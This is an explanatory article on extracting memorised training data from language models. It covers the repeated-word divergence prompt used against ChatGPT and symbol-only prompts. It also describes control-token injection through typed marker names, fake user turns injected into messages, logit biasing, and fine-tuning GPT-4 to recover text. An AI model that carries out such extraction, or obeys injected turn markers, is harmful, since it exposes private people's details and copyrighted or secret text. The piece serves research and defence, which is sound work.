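# Special characters, unusual formatting and the leakage of training data from language models

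## How text reaches a model and how memorised text comes out

Training data leakage occurs when a language model outputs text from the documents it was trained on. A language model learns to predict how a piece of text continues by training on trillions of words, many of them from the public web. It memorises some passages, and the right input makes it reproduce them word for word. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports one such case. Asked to repeat the word "poem" forever, ChatGPT did so several hundred times, then printed a real person's email signature, including contact details.

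A request like that contains no question about the person and does not look like an attempt to obtain private data. Researchers have also extracted text that matches or resembles training data with prompts made only of symbols, such as a run of closing braces, and with only the opening of the template that chat software wraps around each message.

The harm depends on whose text comes out. Leaked personal details expose private people, and Nasr and colleagues found memorised personal information in 16.9% of the ChatGPT outputs they tested for it. Passages from books raise copyright questions. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) concluded, from experiments in August and September 2025, that in-copyright text can still be extracted from commercial models despite their safeguards. Leaks can also expose companies' trade secrets and access keys, which Hartmann, Suri and colleagues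 (2023) count among the security risks in *SoK*, a survey of memorisation.

### From typed characters to token numbers

When a user types "What is 2 + 2?" into a chat service, the message starts as fourteen characters, each with a number in Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing systems. A program called the tokeniser turns these characters into tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or control markers, each stored as a number. The language model reads these token numbers instead of the original characters.

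Hugging Face, which makes a widely used tokeniser library, describes the conversion of text to numbers as four steps in its *Tokenizer* documentation. A normaliser cleans up the raw text. A pre-tokeniser splits it into chunks, roughly one per word. An algorithm breaks each chunk into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and looks up each piece's number. A post-processor then adds any markers the language model requires, such as one for the start of the input.

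Normalisation is optional, according to Hugging Face's *Components*, and developers differ in whether they use it. It deals with the fact that Unicode often has several ways to write what a reader would take for the same thing. An accented letter can be one character, or a plain letter followed by a separate accent. Latin letters and brackets also come in a "full-width" form for East Asian typesetting. The NFC scheme joins the letter and its accent into one character, while NFKC also turns full-width forms into ordinary ones. A tokeniser without a normaliser leaves these variants unchanged, so two strings that look nearly alike can reach the model as quite different tokens. After normalisation, they can reach it as identical ones.

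Many tokenisers split text using byte-pair encoding. Developers run this algorithm once over a large body of text. It starts from single characters, merges the pair that occurs most often into a new unit, and repeats. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Many versions work on bytes, the 256 possible values in which computers store text, so they have no unknown characters and can turn any string, even forty closing braces, into a valid token sequence.

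OpenAI publishes a sample of token numbers for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. In that sample, "What is 2 + 2" appears as seven tokens: 4827 for "What", 382 for "is", 220 for a space, 17 for "2", 659 for "+", and then 220 and 17 again.

Those seven numbers don't show who wrote them, so the chat template adds that information. The template is a fixed pattern of control markers that wraps system, user and assistant messages before the model reads them. The gpt-oss template puts a start marker (number 200006) before the question, then the word "user", then a marker that separates this header from the content (200008). An end marker (200007) follows the question. The template then adds a second start marker and the word "assistant", and the input stops there.

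The model takes the whole sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that signals the end of the reply. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often from only the most probable tokens.

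A chatbot's answer is thus the continuation of a transcript. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* presents this as the key to understanding chat models, because language models all continue a sequence of tokens, with or without chat training. They produce memorised text in the same way, without consulting a separate archive. When a passage of training text is the most likely continuation of the tokens so far, the model outputs it one token at a time, as it would any other answer.

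### Special characters and special tokens

Special characters such as braces, @ and # are ordinary typed symbols that anyone may have good reason to send, and the tokeniser treats them as it treats letters. Special tokens, by contrast, are vocabulary entries that the developer reserves for marking structure, such as the end of a document or the start of a user's turn, and they are not meant to come from user text.

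People confuse special tokens with ordinary text because each special token has a written name that a user can type. The end-of-document marker in several OpenAI models, for example, is written as "endoftext" enclosed in vertical bars and then angle brackets. tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokeniser, can encode those thirteen characters as plain text, producing seven ordinary tokens for the brackets, the bars and three fragments of the word. It can also encode them as the real marker, the single token 50256. By default, it stops with an error because, according to a comment in the code, special tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour.

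The typed name and the real marker look the same in a server's records. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, whose twelve-character turn marker can reach the model as one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both decode to identical text. Whoever runs the tokeniser, not the sender of the message, decides which form the model receives.

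Many operators leave that choice to the default settings. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited 256 chat tokenisers from among the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. With default settings, all of them turned the typed name of a control marker in a user's message into the real marker. This happens because the software usually fills in the chat template as text, including the user's message, and then runs the tokeniser once over the result, so the same function processes both the developer's markers and whatever the user typed.

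That finding concerns open-weight models and does not apply to every commercial service. Nasr and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI blocked the end-of-document token from its interface, but they still extracted training text from ChatGPT by using an ordinary word instead.

### Base models, aligned models and the end-of-document token

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in document after document. Documents vary in length, so developers pack several into each training example and place the end-of-document token between them. The text before this token usually has no bearing on what follows, so the model learns to disregard it and predict the opening of a new document. A person who can insert the real token can therefore make a model disregard the conversation and start a new document like those in its training data.

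A base model has been through pre-training alone, and it only continues text. Developers train it further to produce an aligned model, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Hartmann and colleagues describe the usual sequence as supervised fine-tuning on example prompts and responses, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to adjust the model.

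Further training uses far less text than pre-training. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for two coding models. Pre-training used more than 30 trillion tokens. The next stage, a broad mix of chat, reasoning and coding examples, used about 60 billion, one five-hundredth as many. Three passes over another 40 billion tokens and a round of reinforcement learning followed. The chat markers were not used in pre-training. Poolside set their internal representations at random, and these stayed unchanged until the chat examples were introduced, so any effect a turn marker has on these models' output comes from the later stages.

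Alignment changes which continuations a model is likely to produce, but it seems to erase little of what the model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest training passages that they had extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had printed all of them earlier. They then gave the same openings to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the conversational training and so closer to a base model, and it completed 75%. The comparison is imperfect, since the true base model was never public and the two versions probably had different fine-tuning data, but the passages had plainly survived in both.

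Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later extended this line of work to other aligned systems. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, they presented two attacks that undo alignment and recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models.

### What counts as memorised

Memorisation is the storage, in a model's weights, of training text that the model can reproduce exactly or nearly so. Training data extraction is prompting the model to output that text. Nobody can yet read a passage directly out of the weights of a large model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers must therefore study what they can get the model to output, and that any such measure undercounts what the model has memorised, since a better prompt may always exist.

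Nasr and colleagues use two definitions of memorisation for a passage x in a training set X, where Gen(p) is the text that a model generates from a prompt p. The passage is *extractably* memorised if someone with no access to X can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x. It is *discoverably* memorised if X contains a prompt p followed directly by x, and Gen(p) = x. Auditors who hold the training data can test for discoverable memorisation by splitting a document in two, prompting the model with the beginning and checking whether it generates the rest.

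The auditor's test finds most of what an outsider can extract, along with much that an outsider misses. Nasr and colleagues compared the two tests on the same sample of training sequences for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with a public training set. The outsider's method, which prompted the model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and collected several hundred billion tokens of output, recovered about 35% of the sequences that the auditor's test found. It also recovered 618 that the auditor's test missed.

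Researchers usually count an output as a copy if it contains at least 50 consecutive tokens, somewhat under forty words of English, that exactly match the training data. Nasr and colleagues chose that length by measuring how much overlap occurs by chance. They compared a large training set with news articles written after its creation and found, apart from direct quotations, no shared run longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that figure to be safe and excluded monotonous strings such as repeated spaces and lists of numbers. By this rule, between 0.16% and 1.44% of the tokens generated by nine open models belonged to copied passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, still describe 50 tokens as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as evidence.

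Testing only for exact matches can miss memorised text, as Cooper and colleagues show with a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*. They gave the first part of the sentence to Llama 1 13B, an open-weight base model. Greedy decoding reproduced the rest but ended in an ellipsis where the novel has a full stop, so an exact-match test counts the sentence as not memorised. Yet the model gave the true ending a probability of 0.143, only slightly below the 0.148 for the version with the ellipsis, so a user who sampled repeatedly would see the exact text about once in seven tries. Counting near-verbatim matches, those within a few edits of the original, catches such cases.

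### Confirming a match without the training data

All these tests work only if the researcher can search the training data. The developers of most commercial models keep it secret, so researchers must look for the source elsewhere. They have three ways to do this, which vary widely in strength.

The most rigorous way to check for memorised text is to compare a model's output with a reference corpus, a large body of text that probably overlaps with the hidden training set. Nasr and colleagues merged four public training collections into nine terabytes of text and searched it automatically for 50-token matches. A varied run of that length is very unlikely to match by coincidence, so a match is good evidence of copying. The count of matches is a lower bound, because the model may also have copied passages from documents that the corpus lacks. It also depends on the size of the corpus. With a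 random 200 gigabytes of the nine terabytes, the team would have found slightly under a fifth as much memorised text.

A manual web search can find sources that a reference corpus misses. The team searched Google by hand for the text of 494 ChatGPT outputs, accepting near-verbatim matches, and found 150 of them online. The automatic search of the reference corpus had found only 70. However, searching by hand is slow, and a match shows only that the text is on the web, so one must still infer that the model trained on it. The method also cannot show which of the other 344 outputs the model made up and which came from text that is no longer online or never was.

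The last method compares meaning. Software turns the output and a candidate source into lists of numbers that represent their content, and counts a match if the lists are close enough. This catches paraphrases, which a search for identical wording misses. It is by far the weakest proof of leakage, because two texts on the same subject can score as similar when neither derives from the other. A model can also state a true fact without having memorised any particular document that contains it. Hartmann and colleagues observe that a correct answer may come from memory, reasoning or a lucky guess, while long verbatim passages and personal identifiers are hard to explain except by memory.

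A leak is confirmed only when someone has matched the output to a known source, however convincingly the output reads like a web page or a private email. The distinction between confirmed and unconfirmed leaks is important for experiments with symbol prompts.

### What an attacker controls

How hard a model is to attack depends on how much of the path from characters to probabilities the attacker controls. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot can only send messages. The company's servers normalise the text, apply the chat template and control whether a typed marker becomes a real one. They can also check the reply before the user sees it. The user can send strange text but cannot remove the words and markers that the template puts around it, and usually does not know what the training data contained.

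An attacker who holds the weights runs all of those steps. They can leave out the template, end the prompt with a real end-of-document token, or write the first words of the assistant's reply and let the model continue. They can supply a marker's token number directly instead of typing its name. The attacker can also compute the exact probability of any suspected passage and generate as many outputs as the hardware allows.

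Many systems fall between these cases. A company may run an open-weight model behind its own website, so that visitors can send only text but can look up the model's template and the names of all its markers. Yang and colleagues assume this situation in their audit. Their remedy is a tokeniser that cannot produce a control marker from message text. However, they found that models often obey an imitation marker made of ordinary tokens. When the system message only stated the task, models carried out an instruction injected through a fake user turn typed into the message in 92.8% of attempts with the remedy, against 99.9% without it. They add that no defence in the tokeniser can stop a caller who supplies token numbers.

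The same limit applies to input sanitisation, which checks, changes or rejects input before a model reads it, and to output filters. Hartmann and colleagues accept that output filters may work against an attacker who has only a message interface, because they stop memorised text from reaching the user. The text remains in the weights, however, and an attacker with a copy of them can run the model without sanitisation or filters.

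## Asking a model to repeat one word

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT by sending messages and reading the replies, as any customer could. They had no access to the weights or training data of gpt-3.5-turbo and could not remove the template around their messages. A. Feder Cooper, a member of the team, describes the result in a doctoral thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), as the first large-scale extraction of memorised text from an aligned model in a commercial product. The team published the attack as a preprint in 2023 and, with further experiments, as a peer-reviewed paper in 2025.

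### Why chat models looked safe

Until then, the usual way to extract training text was to give a model a short piece of web text and let it continue. This works on base models, but the chat template makes an aligned model start a new reply instead of continuing the text.

The team therefore had to ask in words for a continuation. They told gpt-3.5-turbo to write out five random tokens and then carry on. In their printed example, the model copied the tokens and asked how it could help. Alignment training adds a second obstacle, because the model may avoid the request. When the team gave it the start of a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, it replied that the user had not supplied complete information, although they later showed that it had memorised the passage.

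Of the 50 million tokens the chat model generated, only 0.02% belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens. The rate was 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, the smallest open-weight model tested with undisclosed training data. The related gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which lacks the conversational training, reached 0.85%, about forty times the chat model's rate. A smaller test in the 2025 version, with 1,000 replies per model, gave 0.08% for the chat model and 2.48% for the instruct model, about thirty times as high.

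Nasr and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo had probably memorised a lot of text that its alignment kept it from reproducing, rather than having memorised very little. Memorisation tends to grow with model size, and a model that performed so well was probably not smaller than the open models in the comparison. The instruct model's high rate of memorised output also suggested that alignment was the reason. To test this, they needed a prompt that would make the chat model behave like a base model again.

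### The prompt and the moment of divergence

The prompt consists of the instruction "Repeat this word forever" followed by a word, such as "poem", written fifty times. The model prints the word several hundred times, then produces unrelated text.

The team calls this divergence. Under the 2025 version's definition, a model diverges only if it first performs the repetitive task correctly, then departs from it and keeps generating text. A model that refuses at the start or repeats the word until it reaches its length limit has not diverged. Cooper writes that gpt-3.5-turbo diverged almost every time. The prompt did not need the word "forever", since the model often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions.

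Most of the text after divergence was nonsense, but a small fraction came word for word from the training data. To collect that fraction, the team sent the same kind of prompt many times, using random sampling to get a different continuation each time, and searched the text that followed the repeated words. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) links this effect of repetition to the attention sink, the first token of an input, which receives far more of the model's attention than its content warrants.

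Nasr and colleagues discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023. In early August several other people independently noticed the same behaviour, but they did not realise that the model was printing training data. The team told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI has since patched this particular prompt.

### What the model printed

The team extracted more than 10,000 unique passages that exactly matched public text, using 200 dollars' worth of queries. The 2025 version reports 27,171 for the same budget, or less than one cent each. During the attack, gpt-3.5-turbo produced memorised text about 150 times as often as it had with the five-token prompts. Memorised text made up roughly 3% of its tokens, about three times the rate of the less aligned instruct model, although the chat model had earlier looked safer than all its rivals.

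The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long, and several hundred passages exceeded 1,000. Many came from non-sensitive sources, such as lists of countries, copyright notices in code and fragments of JavaScript that had probably entered the training set through poor cleaning. The model also printed paragraphs from novels, the whole abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and complete poems, including Poe's "The Raven". It sometimes combined two memorised texts, in one case mixing the wording of two common software licences.

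The repeated word partly influenced the subject of the leaked text. Passages from novels and poems came from prompts containing "book" or "poem", and sexual or violent text was more likely when the repeated word was obscene. But the attacker could not choose which document the model reproduced.

Some of the text that the attack produced contained personal information. The team examined 15,000 outputs, using search patterns to find phone numbers, emails and addresses, and a language model to find names, birthdays and social media handles. They then looked up each candidate in their corpus of public text to exclude details that the attacked model had invented. They found real details in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% did. The 2025 version of the paper counts only phone numbers and email addresses, identified by pattern-matching software,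 and reports them in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. Both percentages describe outputs of the attack and do not give the rate in ordinary conversations.

More than 93% of the memorised passages appeared only once in the team's sample, which suggests that an attacker with a larger budget could have extracted many more. The team applied the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the number of items seen once, twice and so on to predict how often the next item will be new. It gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but the team advises against relying on this figure. On GPT-Neo 6B, the estimate needed about 500 million extracted examples to settle, and the team had less than a thousandth of that number from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's output followed the same curve as GPT-Neo's, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. This extrapolates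 from one much smaller model, and only OpenAI could check it.

### How the team found the matches

The team checked ChatGPT's output against their nine-terabyte corpus of public text. Scanning the whole corpus for every 50-token stretch of output would have taken far too long, so they built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Software can find a passage in this index by halving the remaining range at each step. The index took up 45 terabytes, so the team split it into 32 parts that fitted into memory one at a time. Building and searching it took three weeks on one large machine.

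The search still undercounts, because it misses near-copies and because OpenAI also trains on licensed and proprietary text that the corpus lacks. The count grew as the team enlarged the corpus, and from that growth they estimated that doubling the corpus might reveal another 20%, provided the new text resembled the old.

The Pile, a 400-gigabyte collection, contained more of ChatGPT's memorised passages than RefinedWeb, which is more than twice as large. Researchers will find more copies in a corpus that resembles the hidden training set than in a larger one that does not. Comparisons of leak rates between companies also depend on how closely the corpus resembles each company's training data.

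An attacker would not normally have such an index, so would need another way to tell real passages from nonsense. The team tried a score that compares how predictable a text is for the model with how far zlib, an ordinary compression program, can shrink it. Text that the model predicts easily but zlib cannot shrink much is more likely to be memorised. The team found about 30% of the best-scoring outputs in a manual web search and about 15% in the corpus, which they call high precision. But the shares were 30% and 14% among all 494 outputs that they checked by hand, so the score seems to have added little, and most of what an attacker collected this way would still be unconfirmed.

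### Which words work

In the 2023 experiments, the attack succeeded only with words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. When the team asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat a word made of several tokens, it either kept repeating the word correctly or replied that the task would not be productive. It never started repeating the word and then switched to other text.

The team could measure how the difference grew with repetition in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI published that model's token probabilities but not the chat model's. They tested 40 words of each token length. For one-token words, the probability that the model would repeat the word again fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand.

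Single-token words also differ widely in how much training text they yield. Asking for "company" yielded 164 times as much as asking for "know". Some words make the model diverge less often, and some lead to less memorised text when it does diverge. The 2025 version ranks about a hundred tokens by the number of passages they yielded. "Company" and "one" come first, while "thing", "know" and "to" are near the bottom and yielded almost nothing. "Poem", the word in the published example, is in the middle. No obvious property of meaning or grammar separates the more productive words from the rest, and the team offers no explanation for the order.

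The ranking also includes symbols, none near the top. The hyphen, backslash, plus sign and asterisk are around the middle, and the ampersand and @ sign are close to the end. On this model, at least, a common English noun worked better than any symbol in the list.

The tokeniser determines whether a repeated word reaches the model as one repeated number or as a repeating pattern of two or three, and on gpt-3.5-turbo this determined whether the attack worked at all. The same word may be one token in one company's vocabulary and several in another's, so a word that works on one model may not work on another. But the tokeniser worked correctly in these attacks. The messages were ordinary text, with no special tokens and no unusual characters for a filter to remove. The leak came from the model's response to a long run of identical tokens, together with the text it had memorised.

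### Later models

When the paper was published, the team knew of no other commercial model on which the attack worked. The 2025 version reports that the attack failed on GPT-4 but extracted some training text from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens it then generated were copied from 23 different documents. The extraction cost $113, or almost $5 per document.

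*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports results from the same test on Google's newer models, using 30 prompts for each of 125 single-token characters. The Gemini 2.5 models diverged in about 59% of cases, and the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite in about 69%. When a model did not diverge, it had often refused or misunderstood the request. About 0.2% of the text after divergence matched training data, and much of the matching text was boilerplate code or standard web text. Google can compare outputs with its own training data, so this figure should avoid the undercounting in outside researchers' estimates.

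Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, tested the attack on six open-weight models, with 500 prompts for each. Llama 2 70B, a base model, diverged in 78% of cases, but only 0.2% of its replies contained an exact copy of 50 tokens. Two other base models, Llama 1 65B and OLMo 7B, gave no exact copies. The three aligned Llama models gave no copies, even when Ko and colleagues allowed up to ten mismatched tokens. Ko and colleagues may have missed some copies because they searched public collections that only approximate Llama's training data.

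Three published replies from Llama 2 70B show the possible outcomes. When asked to repeat "dictionary", the model kept repeating it. "Debug" led to nonsense, and the euro sign led to the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd".

The table compares these results. The units in the last column vary because some teams counted tokens and others counted replies.

| Model | Tested by | Diverged | Memorised text |
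|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Nasr and colleagues | almost always | about 3% of tokens |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Nasr and colleagues | 44% | 0.35% of tokens after divergence |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | Google | about 69% | about 0.2% of text after divergence |
| Gemini 2.5 models | Google | about 59% | about 0.2% of text after divergence |
| Pythia 1.4B | Nasr and colleagues | 85.3% | under 0.05% of cases |
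| Llama 2 70B | Ko and colleagues | 78% | 0.2% of replies |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, Llama 3-Instruct 70B, Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B | Ko and colleagues | not reported | none |

Models therefore often diverge but rarely leak training data when they do. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve open models. All of them diverged, at rates that had no clear relation to model size. Yet some of these models have memorised a good deal. With five-token Wikipedia prompts, 0.79% of the tokens from LLaMA 65B belonged to copied passages, close to the rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. When asked to repeat a word, LLaMA 65B diverged into memorised text in less than 0.14% of cases.

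The team speculates that gpt-3.5-turbo leaked so much more because OpenAI may have trained it on the same data many times, which lets a developer get better performance from a smaller and cheaper model. In support, they show that among models other researchers trained for between one and 44 passes over the data, those with more passes leaked a larger share of their training sets. The extra passes could explain how much gpt-3.5-turbo memorised, but not why repeating a word extracted that text from it and hardly ever from LLaMA.

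The attack is also a poor choice for base models. On Llama 2 70B, Ko and colleagues got exact copies in 0.2% of replies with the repeated word, 8.6% with five-token Wikipedia prompts and 10.8% with twenty tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. A base model has no chat behaviour to break, so simpler prompts reach its memorised text more easily. The aligned models also resisted the simpler prompts, with random tokens succeeding in at most 1.2% of replies.

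A model that doesn't leak training data when asked to repeat a word may still have memorised a great deal. Nasr and colleagues showed this for GPT-4 with a second attack, which uses the service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. They supplied 1,000 passages already extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo. In each example, the first few tokens were the user's message and the whole passage was the reply, so that the model would learn to complete text again instead of conversing. The training cost about 30 dollars. Afterwards, 11.35% of the tokens GPT-4 generated were part of copied passages, up from 0.60%, and almost none of the copies came from the 1,000 examples. The same training raised the share for gpt-3.5-turbo to 16.9%, nearly six times the share from the repeated-word attack.

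Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of the aligned models that produced no training data in the repeated-word test, reached 1.44% under this treatment, compared with 4.11% for the base model from which Meta made it. The aligned model had therefore memorized text that the repeated-word prompt failed to extract. Attackers who can only send messages cannot use this second method, so the results on later models are a real improvement in protection against them.

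Nobody appears to have published a test of the repeated-word prompt on a model released in 2026. The closest recent measurement is in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which covers open models, including OLMo 3, whose training data researchers can search. When given the opening of a training document, OLMo 3 produced the true next 50 tokens in 1.28% of its replies. The rate was 0.2% for sequences that occur once in the training data and 2.8% for those that occur at least ten times. For Comma, another open model, the corresponding rates were 0.9% and 48.5%, though the second figure comes from only 26 prompts.

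## Prompts made only of symbols

In *Special Characters Attack*, Bai, Pei and colleagues (2024) tried prompts made only of strings of braces, punctuation marks or single letters, whereas the repeated-word prompt includes an instruction in English. They published the work in May 2024, about six months after the repeated-word attack became public, and claimed that some symbols are "stronger memory triggers".

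Bai and colleagues started from the observation that certain symbols tend to appear near certain kinds of text on the web. Braces fill JSON files, which store data as labelled fields, while the @ sign appears in email addresses and # in social media posts. A model that learns to predict web text also learns these associations. They supposed that the model may memorise some of them, so that a prompt of symbols alone could make the model reproduce the text that surrounded those symbols in its training data.

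The prompts contain only ordinary typed characters, so no special token enters the model's input.

### How the prompts are built

The attack uses three sets of characters. The first is eight structural symbols, all brackets or braces, that mark where a piece of code or data begins and ends. The second is 22 other symbols, such as @ and #. The third is the 26 letters of the English alphabet, included for comparison because prompts made from them are equally meaningless but have no special link to code, emails or posts.

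Bai and colleagues combined the characters in five ways:

- one character, repeated
- a random mixture from a single set
- a random mixture from all three sets
- three blocks in a row, one from each set
- the same three blocks with their characters shuffled

The prompts had 37 different lengths, from 10 to 1,024 characters.

To compare the sets, Bai and colleagues used the first two methods, which stay within one set. The 22 other symbols give 22 repeated strings and one mixture, each used five times at each of 37 lengths, for a total of 4,255 prompts. The paper prints 4,225, but its own formula gives 4,255. The same calculation gives 1,665 prompts for the structural symbols and 4,995 for the letters, or 10,915 in all.

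Almost all of these prompts are therefore a single character repeated many times, so the experiment closely resembles the repeated-word attack. One difference is how the prompts are tokenised. Byte-pair encoding merges sequences that are common in its source text, and rows of hyphens, equals signs or closing braces are common in code. A string of 1,000 identical symbols may therefore become far fewer, longer tokens, while 1,000 mixed symbols stay closer to one token each.

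### What ChatGPT produced

Bai and colleagues report the share of prompts that led to text resembling training data, such as a plausible web page or a piece of a program, and the share that led to a confirmed leak. The table shows both for ChatGPT.

| Characters in the prompt | Prompts | Output read like training data | Confirmed leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural symbols | 1,665 | 44% | 2.6% |
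| Other symbols | 4,255 | 49% | 3.6% |
| Letters | 4,995 | 24% | 2.0% |
| All three sets | 10,915 | 37% (4,018) | 2.7% (298) |

For every confirmed leak, twelve or thirteen other outputs looked like leaks but were not confirmed. The figures don't show how many of these the model copied from sources the search missed and how many it made up, so the confirmed rate of 2.7% is a lower bound and 37% is an upper bound that is probably far too high.

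The leaked material included code, web pages and personal information, and the published examples contain real addresses. Whether an address is real matters a great deal to the person concerned. A model can also produce an address that belongs to nobody but looks just as convincing, with a valid street name, town and postcode.

### Do symbols work better than letters?

Symbols did about twice as well as letters when outputs were judged by their resemblance to training data. But this measure favours symbols. A prompt full of braces, unlike one full of the letter "k", steers the model towards code or structured data, and code with conventional names and layout looks as if it came from a real file whether or not the model copied it.

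The gap narrows when only confirmed leaks are counted, which is a fairer test. The other symbols still had a clearly higher rate than letters, with about 153 confirmed leaks in 4,255 prompts against about 100 in 4,995. If the two sets were equally effective, chance would produce a gap that large far less than once in ten thousand experiments. The structural symbols had about 43 confirmed leaks in 1,665 prompts, also a higher rate than letters, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in seven. The evidence is therefore weak for braces, the most natural example of the theory.

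Even the stronger result is somewhat uncertain, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, while prompts that repeat the same character probably succeed or fail together. Individual tokens differed enormously in the repeated-word experiments, so one or two productive symbols could account for most of their set's lead.

On other models, letters did better than symbols. These were Falcon, an open-weight family from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Meta's Llama 3. If memorised links between symbols and text were the main cause, symbols should do better on any model trained on large amounts of web text and code. The mixed results better fit a simpler explanation, that many kinds of meaningless input can bring out memorised text and that which characters work best depends on the model and its tokeniser.

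Bai and colleagues also did not compare their prompts directly with repeated words, although they present symbols as the stronger trigger. The published figures for the two attacks cannot be compared either, because Nasr and colleagues counted the share of generated tokens that belonged to copied passages, while Bai and colleagues counted the share of prompts that led to a leak. The two teams also confirmed their matches differently and attacked ChatGPT at different times, and OpenAI had changed the service in between. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Nasr and colleagues' ranking of repeated tokens, in which several common English words yielded more than any symbol.

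### Length, alignment and model size

Bai and colleagues grouped their results by prompt length, but they divided the successes in each group by the total number of prompts instead of the number in that group. A group that contains more of the 37 lengths gets a higher percentage for that reason alone, so the percentages cannot show which lengths work best. A proper comparison would also have to count tokens, because of the merging described above.

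A similar error affects two of the models in the comparison, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a chat model that academic researchers made by fine-tuning Llama. For both, the percentages for the other symbols are based on the number of letter prompts, and the percentages for letters on the number of prompts with those symbols. If the prompt sets had the same relative sizes as in the ChatGPT test, the printed figures are about 15% too low for the symbols and about 17% too high for the letters. Correcting them strengthens the evidence for symbols on those two models.

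Alignment made a large difference for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained heavily to refuse and to answer safely. The model leaked almost nothing in response to symbols. Ko and colleagues later found that its 70-billion-parameter version also resisted the repeated-word prompts and gave exact copies in only 0.2% of its replies to repeated end-of-text tokens. But ChatGPT is aligned too, and the two sets of symbols together produced nearly 200 confirmed leaks from it. Alignment methods therefore differ widely in how they affect leakage, and a developer cannot assume that its own method protects against symbol prompts.

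Larger models usually memorise more. In tests by Ko and colleagues, repeated end-of-text tokens produced exact copies in 1.0% of replies from Llama 1 65B and 0.8% from Llama 2 70B, compared with 0.2% from the much smaller OLMo 7B. They link the lower figure to OLMo's limited capacity, but OLMo also had different training data, so size may not be the whole explanation.

### The control-token account

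Bai and colleagues also proposed that a string of symbols makes the model more likely to *output* a control token, a special token such as the end-of-document marker. Once the marker is part of the sequence, the model starts a fresh document, as it did in pre-training, and that document may be one it has memorised.

The user sends only braces or punctuation, and the model itself produces the marker, unlike when a user inserts a special token into the prompt. Software that turns typed markers into plain text would therefore not interrupt the process.

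This explanation also requires the model to keep generating text after it outputs an end marker. Chat software normally stops the reply at that point, so a leak could follow only if the software does not treat that particular marker as the end of the reply, or lets the model continue past it.

To test the idea, Bai and colleagues built a variant of the attack that makes control tokens more likely. A model computes the probability of each token from a score called a logit. Adding a fixed amount *b* to the score of one token changes its probability from *p* to

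*p′ = p·eᵇ / (p·eᵇ + 1 − p)*

where *e* is about 2.718. To take an illustrative case, if a marker has a probability of 1% and *b* is 4, its new probability is about 36%. The attacker does not have to change the prompt or the weights.

With the added bias, the number of successful outputs rose from 32 to 54 on Llama 2 and from 5 to 53 on Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on programming code. The more than tenfold increase on Code Llama is good evidence that producing control tokens can lead a model to output text of this kind.

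It is weaker evidence that symbols work this way, because raising the probability of a marker might have the same effect after any prompt, including an ordinary question. Testing this would require a run with the bias but without the symbols. Ko and colleagues' results also suggest that control tokens do little by themselves. On Llama 2 70B, a prompt of repeated end-of-text tokens extracted exact copies less than a tenth as often as short snippets from Wikipedia did.

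The variant also requires more access than the basic attack, because an attacker who can only type into a chat window cannot alter token scores. The attacker needs either a service that lets developers adjust these scores or a copy of the weights, and someone with the weights can insert the marker directly. The variant is therefore mainly useful for testing the explanation.

### Tests since 2024

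No team appears to have repeated the symbol attack on newer models. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes it as exploiting models' ability to complete patterns, but adds no new measurements. Ko and colleagues compared their method with several earlier attacks, but not the symbol attack. The closest result in their paper is the psalm that Llama 2 70B printed after a repeated euro sign.

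*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compares several ways to start text generation in a model whose training data researchers can search. A prefix attack supplies the opening of a real training document, while the other methods use a natural sentence, a single common word, or no prompt. Natural sentences drew out little training data. The longest copied stretch averaged 13 to 18 tokens, compared with 25 to 32 for the prefix attack, and most of the complete matches were short phrases such as "Thank you!" that a model could easily write by chance.

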